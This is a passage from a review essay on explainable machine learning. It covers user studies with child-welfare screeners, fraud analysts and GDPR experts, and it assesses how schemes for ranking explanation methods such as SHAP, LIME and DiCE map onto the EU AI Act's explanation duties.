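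| Past results | Typical facts about children with this score, and how many were removed | 20.5% | Better for training |
| What-if tool | The new score if a factor changed | 16.4% | Could look like advice about causes |
| Overall importance | Which factors matter most to the model in general | 0% | Better for training |
| Similar cases | What happened to families with similar records | Not tested | Could cause bias and self-fulfilling prophecies |

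The similar-cases view shows what engineers can learn from experts. The method is technically reasonable, but screeners are discouraged from judging one family by what happened to another. The researchers learned this from a mock-up, before asking anyone to make decisions with it.

Screeners also helped improve the factor list. The model was a lasso regression, a weighted sum whose training sets many weights to zero. Such models count as interpretable, but this one's 461 inputs still confused people. A child's age appeared both as a number and as several yes-or-no age bands, so a band could have a large effect while the number had none. The researchers added these contributions together, as a lender can with several measures of late payment. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings" and showed only the ten largest factors unless a screener asked for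 more.

The first two changes make the explanation easier to read without making it less faithful. They also qualify Rudin's case for simple models, because a simple formula is of little use to people who cannot understand its inputs.

Testing with screeners mattered too, because a study of only data and social scientists would have greatly overestimated how much screeners would depend on the score. The researchers gave the same task to 12 such scientists with no experience of child-welfare screening, who reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4% of their reviews. The screeners reported doing so in 15.6% of theirs.

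But the 91.8% measures whether screeners thought the list helped, not whether it improved their decisions. The researchers used synthetic records with no real outcomes, so they could not tell whether a decision was right. They also did not report any use of Sibyl in live screening.

### Measuring fraud analysts' decisions

Fraud detection makes it easier to measure whether explanations help, because a company usually learns later which purchases were fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with three professional analysts who review online purchases for a large retailer. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

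In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each transaction. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third, an explanation as well. The explanation came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which credits each input with the changes in the prediction along a decision tree's branches. Comparing the second and third stages isolates the effect of the explanation.

The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction details. Seeing the score made them faster but much less accurate. All three kinds of explanation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied little between cases.

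Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, doubted that a retailer already showing its analysts a score should add explanations based on the experiment, because the setup differed from the analysts' real work. Half of the experiment's transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts normally review. It also counted every mistake equally, whatever the purchase was worth.

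Whether explanations make fraud analysts more accurate can depend on the share of purchases that are fraudulent. Suppose that without explanations, analysts catch 80% of frauds and approve 80% of legitimate purchases. Explanations make them more suspicious, so they catch 90% of frauds but approve only 75% of legitimate purchases. Their overall accuracy rises if more than a third of the purchases are fraudulent and falls if fewer are.

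| Share of fraud | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the first experiment | 80% | 82.5% |
| 15%, as in normal work | 80% | 77.25% |

The explanations affect the analysts the same way in both rows. They seem helpful in the first row only because the experiment contains far more fraud than the analysts normally see.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

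$$\text{PDR}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,B+\alpha F}{(1+\lambda)\,L}$$

Here B is the total value of legitimate purchases that analysts block, F is the value of frauds they approve and L is the value of all legitimate purchases. The weight α covers the full cost of a fraud, including card fees. A blocked customer abandons the purchase with probability β and never returns with probability δ. The customer's future business is worth λ times the current purchase.

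Suppose that α is 1.5, β is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and λ is 1, and that the legitimate purchases in a batch of 100 transactions are worth $8,500. An analyst whose only mistakes are approving two $1,000 frauds is 98% accurate but loses 17.6% of the possible revenue. Another analyst, whose only mistakes are blocking ten legitimate $50 purchases, is 90% accurate and loses 2.1%. An explanation that helped analysts avoid small mistakes could therefore raise accuracy while barely increasing the retailer's revenue.

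The second experiment used the same analysts and retailer but new transactions, with the normal share of fraud. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. Analysts could also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Some explanations were random or irrelevant. If analysts do just as well with those, any benefit comes from something other than accurate reasons, such as spending longer on the case.

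In this more realistic setting, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter helped with the task. The explanations may still have had an effect, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession. But the second experiment is better evidence for the retailer than the first, because its cases and measure of success were much closer to the analysts' job.

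An earlier study of anaesthetists shows why the score-only condition matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe how five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. None of them saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

The analysts in the fraud experiments tested general-purpose methods that they had not helped to adapt, so the experiments do not show that building explanations with experts fails. Sibyl's screeners helped to adapt theirs, but nobody measured the effect on their decisions. The direct test would compare decisions made with standard explanations, explanations that experts helped to design, or the score alone.

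### Asking legal experts about a refused loan

Legal experts can judge whether an explanation gives people what they are legally entitled to. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to act as the in-house legal adviser of an imaginary bank whose model had refused two loans, one correctly and one by mistake. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about the explanations, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

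Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were a SHAP chart for that decision, a set of varied counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE. The first LORE rule led to the refusal, and the second was a similar rule that would lead to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
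|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one decision | 8 | Split | Split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Split | No or unsure | Split |

The numbers are too small to rank the methods, but none clearly satisfied the experts. Several experts had trouble understanding the explanations. They generally preferred text together with charts and, much like Górski, wanted the bank to give a reason for its decision as well as describe the calculation. One suggested a layered explanation that would let customers click for more detail.

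They disagreed about counterfactuals. One liked that a customer could use them to check that the bank had entered the data correctly. Another thought they would please customers by telling them how to improve their chances, but would not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The researchers designed the study before the EU's highest court suggested in its 2025 judgment that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

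The experts' assigned role may also have influenced their answers. In the questionnaire, which they answered as the bank's adviser, they saw no potential conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's. In the interviews, which also invited their personal opinions, some did see conflict, including one who saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight people with legal, compliance or technical jobs about the EU's AI Act. The interviewees found its demands for explanation vague, feared that companies would give superficial explanations just to comply, and wanted separate rules for different industries. Two also said that making a model more transparent usually makes it less accurate. This claim is too general, since interpretable models have often been as accurate as opaque ones in health and criminal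 justice. Knowing an industry or its regulations does not make someone a reliable judge of how well different models perform.

### Where experts can mislead designers

Experts may prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one. In the Sibyl test, one screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had greatly lowered a child's risk score, and wrote that the missing dates could not be protective. Hiding that factor would have made the explanation more believable but less faithful. It is better to keep the factor in the explanation and ask whether the model should use it.

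Trust is a poor goal for the same reason. When Zytek and colleagues asked screeners what made them trust the model, the most common answer was that the score matched their intuition. Designers who aimed only for trust could achieve it by confirming what screeners already believed. Amarasinghe and colleagues also cite research in which explanations led people to trust biased models.

Experts can also share their institution's blind spots. The doctors on the pneumonia project questioned the asthma finding but missed a similar pattern for chronic lung disease. The same could happen at a child-protection agency. Its records show which families it chose to investigate and which children it removed, and the experienced screeners who made those choices may find the resulting pattern reasonable.

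Child welfare workers also disagree with each other. Some Colorado screeners wanted to see similar past cases, but others objected. In Allegheny County, one worker thought the score had made decisions more consistent, while another said it should have no role. A team that consults only a few people may therefore get a different design depending on whom it invites. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports interviews with a wider group of 20 people, including caseworkers, supervisors, programme directors, therapists and data specialists.

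Designers cannot learn what families need from staff alone, even if all the staff agree. *Better Together?* (2025), a paper on a field experiment in child protection, notes that families often never learn about a report that the agency decides not to investigate. These families cannot correct a mistake in the record that might raise their score next time. A screener might want a short list of factors for a five-minute discussion, while a parent might first want to know what the agency has recorded.

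For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), researchers asked parents and social workers what would be fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a workshop-based study of affected communities, which found that people's general distrust of the child-welfare system affected how they saw predictive tools. A clearer explanation of a tool's score would not remove that distrust.

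### What the evidence supports

Experts should join before the developers decide what to predict. Zytek and colleagues brought screeners in after others had built the model, and assumed that its prediction was useful. The Allegheny workers objected mainly to a very similar prediction. Kawakami and colleagues describe another project in which data scientists wanted to predict who would stay unemployed for a long time, but the caseworkers wanted quite different kinds of help. Improving the explanation after the model was built would not have resolved that disagreement.

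Once the purpose is clear, experts are well placed to choose the wording, group related inputs and reject explanations that do not fit their work. Developers still need to check that the explanation remains faithful to the model after each change. Staff should also keep access to the original records, which probably helped the Allegheny workers recognise bad scores.

Researchers then need to test the finished design on realistic cases, using a measure that reflects the harm different mistakes cause. A hotline could show some teams the score alone and others the score with reasons. The experiment in *Better Together?* suggests that agencies will allow such research. Judging the results would be harder than in fraud detection, because an investigation can change what happens to a child, and an agency may never learn what happened in a family it did not investigate. Researchers would need evidence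 from outside the agency, such as hospital records of injuries, as well as the agency's own decisions to remove children.

Recent work still concentrates on design. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) is a participatory study with social-service practitioners. Dhar and colleagues propose a procedure that starts by asking who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. The procedure can help a team plan its work with experts, but they illustrate it with an imagined case, which does not show that it helps people make better decisions.

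## Ranking explanation methods against the EU AI Act

Sibyl's designers worked with screeners for a year, and a team in another field would have to start again. Some researchers have therefore tried to write a general scheme for developers that matches explanation methods to legal duties. The EU's AI Act is an obvious starting point because the same few articles apply to software for hiring, benefits, schools, policing and courts.

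### What the act requires

The act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) divides into two groups. The first is certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and their safety components. The second is uses in eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

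A provider, the company that develops a system, can decide for itself that an Annex III system is not high-risk if, for example, the system only does a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as most scoring tools do. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Kowalski expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

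Three articles matter most for explanations. The organisation that uses a system is called the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions on its purpose, abilities and limits |
| 14 | Provider | The person overseeing the system | A design that lets this person understand the output and override it |
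| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Michigan experiments suggest that a heatmap would not be enough to protect clinicians from it.

Article 86, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the article covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output.

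The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient therefore has no right under the article to an explanation when the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, so a refused borrower will usually rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. The right should be most useful to people such as rejected job applicants, students and welfare claimants.

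### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, came into force six days before that date and postponed many of them. Its stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

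Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The regulation's new dates cover only the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, makes no exception for it.

Few people can yet use the Article 86 right to an explanation, probably. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates, the act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that now uses software to screen CVs could argue that Article 86 does not apply to it, because the software went into service before December 2027. The postponed part of the act also includes the rules that define a high-risk system, the deployer's duty to tell people about the system, and the provider's duty to supply the instructions on which an explanation would draw.

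The employer seems to have the better argument, because Article 111 limits the whole act, not just the postponed part. A rejected applicant could reply that lawmakers chose which parts to postpone and did not postpone this right. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

### Turning legal clauses into scores

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) present the most detailed scheme in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. A legal expert among them coded each provision by who receives the explanation, whether it concerns one output or the whole system, and whether it comes before or after a decision. The researchers then worked out which properties an explanation would need.

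| Property | Meaning | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | Names only inputs that influenced the output | Required | Preferable |
| No false negatives | Omits only inputs that did not matter | Required | Required |
| Completeness | Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required within reason |
| Stability | Similar cases get similar explanations | Required | Required |
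| Adversarial robustness | Is hard to manipulate | Partly required | Required |
| Sparsity | Names few inputs | Required | Not required |

The researchers reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 algorithms and selected the ten methods that appeared in at least ten of the surveys. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on every property. They used ChatGPT to generate the initial scores, then revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

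A formula combines these scores for each article:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\qquad\text{where}\qquad w_i=\frac{\sum_s\lambda_s q_s}{\sum_s\lambda_s}$$

Here q is a method's score on one property, divided by five. The weight λ is 1 for a required property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that is partly required. The first three properties in the table belong to the faithfulness category, the next two to robustness, and sparsity to complexity. The formula takes a weighted average within each category, w, and then averages the m categories that the article requires.

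Before scoring, the ranking excludes methods that give the wrong kind of explanation for the legal requirement. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how an input affects a model's output on average, so it cannot be used under Article 86 to explain why one person was rejected.

SHAP scores 5 on both of the faithfulness properties that Article 86 requires, which gives 1.00. It scores 4 on stability and 4 on adversarial robustness, so its robustness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80. Its sparsity score of 3 gives 0.60. The average of the three is 0.80, the highest of any method. Applying the same calculation to the other published scores gives this ranking:

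| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules extracted with SHAP's help) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (minimal features that settle the result) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (varied counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE (one person's curve for each input) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
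| RuleFit (rules plus a weighted sum) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree that imitates the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The paper lists only the top three methods and ranks RuleSHAP third, without showing that CEM and DiCE tie with it. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with a score of 0.84, ahead of RuleSHAP (0.70) and partial dependence plots (0.65).

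Sovrano and colleagues say the scores indicate promising methods but do not prove compliance. They suggest that companies keep SHAP results in the technical file and show users simpler rules or trees.

### How firm the ranking is

SHAP's lead depends on some generous scores. It gets full marks for avoiding false positives, but one version of the Shapley value can attribute a decision to an applicant's rent even when the formula does not use rent. Its 4 for stability applies only when the model and input stay fixed. Even then, Hwang and colleagues found that a new background sample can change which feature ranks first.

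SHAP's score of 4 for adversarial robustness is also hard to defend. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites research in which both SHAP and LIME were manipulated to hide discrimination, yet LIME scores only 1 for this property. If SHAP also scored 1, and its stability score fell to 2, its robustness would drop to 0.33 and its total to 0.64, which would rank it fifth.

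Sovrano and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the legal weights, which they varied by up to 0.2. They did not vary the methods' scores, which are much less certain. For Article 86, all but one of the required properties have the same weight, so changing the weights together was unlikely to affect the ranking of the methods.

Another problem is that averaging lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. Anchors comes second because its brevity makes up for the lowest possible score on stability, even though the scheme treats stability as required. Legal requirements do not usually allow such trade-offs. A lender cannot excuse an inaccurate denial letter by pointing out that it is short. The paper also mentions minimum thresholds, which would be closer to how law works. If a method needed at least 3 on every required property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would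 remain for Article 86.

The properties also leave out part of what Article 86 requires. A deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision, and no method on the list can show whether a recruiter read an application or just accepted the software's score. Showing that requires a record of what the recruiter did. The scheme excludes interpretable models that make the decision themselves, so an employer can't use it to compare a published scorecard with an opaque model with SHAP, even though the scorecard might be the better choice.

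Nobody has yet tested the ranking in a real deployment. The closest evidence comes from the GDPR experts who advised an imaginary bank. They were slightly more positive about DiCE's counterfactuals than about SHAP as a basis for contesting a decision. Helping people contest decisions is one of Article 86's purposes, so these answers, though from very few experts, give some reason to doubt that SHAP should rank so far above DiCE for that article.

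### Other laws need other properties

Other laws also apply to the systems that the AI Act covers. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares three areas of European and German law using a list of 17 properties. Twelve describe explanations themselves, and five describe the process around them, such as whether anyone keeps a record.

One area is the duty of care that company directors owe, which matters when, for example, a director buys a rival company because a model valued it highly and the purchase goes badly. Under a 2011 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, directors who lack expertise may rely on an outside expert if the expert is independent, qualified and has all the relevant information, and if the directors check the advice for plausibility. Fresz and colleagues apply this to AI and argue that a plausibility check means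 looking for false assumptions and gaps in the model's advice itself. They therefore disagree with some scholars who think that directors need only compare the advice with their own experience of the market.

| | Directors' duty of care | Data protection | Product safety and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that advice is plausible | Understand a decision and object to it | Find defects in the model |
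| Reader | Laypeople and domain experts | Laypeople | Machine learning experts |
| Same explanation every time | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Complete but compact | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Lasting record | Needed | Not listed | Needed |
| Suggested explanation | Feature attribution | Counterfactuals with feature attribution | Interpretable model or explanation of the whole model |

An engineer looking for defects can run an unstable method many times, and each run might reveal a different fault. An applicant who receives only one explanation cannot do this. The engineer can also use a very incomplete explanation, such as one that shows only whether the model used a protected characteristic. A method could therefore be unsuitable for a rejection letter but still useful for testing the same software.

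All three areas require explanations that match the model, which Fresz and colleagues say most current methods cannot guarantee. They suggest instead running several methods and checking whether the results agree. This is a weak safeguard because methods that agree may all be wrong, and Krishna and colleagues found that methods often contradict each other. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to settle such conflicts.

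### Six properties and a flowchart

*XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) reduces the 17 properties to six that are easier to use. An explanation should be faithful, robust to small changes, clear to laypeople, comparable with expert knowledge, actionable, and practical to compute for large models. The paper's flowchart always includes faithfulness among the priorities and helps a team choose the others based on what the system does and who will read the explanation.

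Their example is software that watches students on camera during an exam and estimates whether they are cheating. Because this is surveillance, the flowchart gives priority to clarity. A school that wants to compare the software's judgements with its own experience should also prioritize robustness and comparability with expert knowledge. If the software is a neural network that works directly from the video, saliency maps may be the school's only option. The developer could instead build a model that first extracts facial features and then uses them to estimate whether a student is cheating, which would make counterfactuals possible. Unlike the ranking by Sovrano and colleagues, this approach can lead a team to change the model as well as the explanation.

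Both schemes are meant to help with the right to an explanation in Article 86, but they point towards different methods for a job applicant rejected by CV-screening software. Němeček and colleagues would give priority to explanations that are faithful, clear, actionable and comparable with expert knowledge, which points towards counterfactuals. Sovrano and colleagues require stability and do not score actionability, which favours SHAP.

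The flowchart also treats recourse, or learning how to change a decision, as the main purpose for the person affected. But a student wrongly accused of cheating needs to contest the accusation by showing that she was looking at the clock, not learn how to avoid suspicion next time. Němeček and colleagues also drop the requirement for a lasting record, because computers can save any explanation. But the student needs the school to have saved the explanation and the video before her hearing.

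### Can anyone score a vague law?

Developers have to design systems before December 2027, so they cannot wait for every legal question to be settled. Sovrano and colleagues point out that small companies especially struggle to work out which methods would help them comply. If a court ruled that Article 86 requires completeness, Sovrano and colleagues could update their scheme by changing one entry in the table and recalculating. Fresz and colleagues argue that unclear rules hold back innovation more than regulation itself does, and suggest that official standards could recommend properties or methods for particular uses.

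Critics think the law does not support this kind of precision. Hummel, Burden and colleagues (2025) report in *The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI* that Gyevnar and colleagues had earlier warned against treating the act's broad transparency requirements as engineering instructions. Němeček and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether the act requires explanation methods at all. A provider might be able to satisfy Article 13 with good instructions and thorough test results.

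Hummel and colleagues also found a mismatch in their own project, software that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. Hospital coordinators use the predictions when choosing which patients to move. Most of the act's duties concern the provider and the hospital, and none sets technical requirements based on what the coordinators need. The software could therefore comply with the law and still give them little help.

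Some of the vagueness should be temporary. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for Articles 9 to 15 and 17, and the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Neither list includes Article 86, so courts will probably have to decide what "clear and meaningful" requires. They may look to the 2025 judgment on similar wording in the GDPR.

The critics are right about the ranking, but their objections apply less to the questions behind it. Any team can usefully ask who will read an explanation, what it must explain and when. The answers can rule out a method in every setting, as they do with partial dependence plots for individual decisions. Faithfulness also remains relevant across settings because all three schemes require it, though a team still has to decide what it is claiming in the explanation. Teams can also reuse the definitions of the other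 properties, so that lawyers and engineers are at least discussing the same thing.

The scores do not apply as well to other models and data. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP and found it much more stable on some data sets than on others, so no single stability score can describe the method. Explanation quality can also differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 study that found it was lower for demographic minorities. A developer therefore has to measure these properties on its own model and data, and separately for each group.

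The weights and the baseline also depend on the setting. A rejected applicant may need a short, stable explanation, while an engineer may prefer a long, unstable one that reveals more faults. A US lender can choose between the two baselines in the official commentary, but the AI Act specifies none for an employer. The employer would have to decide whether to compare a rejected applicant with everyone who applied or with those who narrowly got an interview, and SHAP's score would be 0.80 either way.
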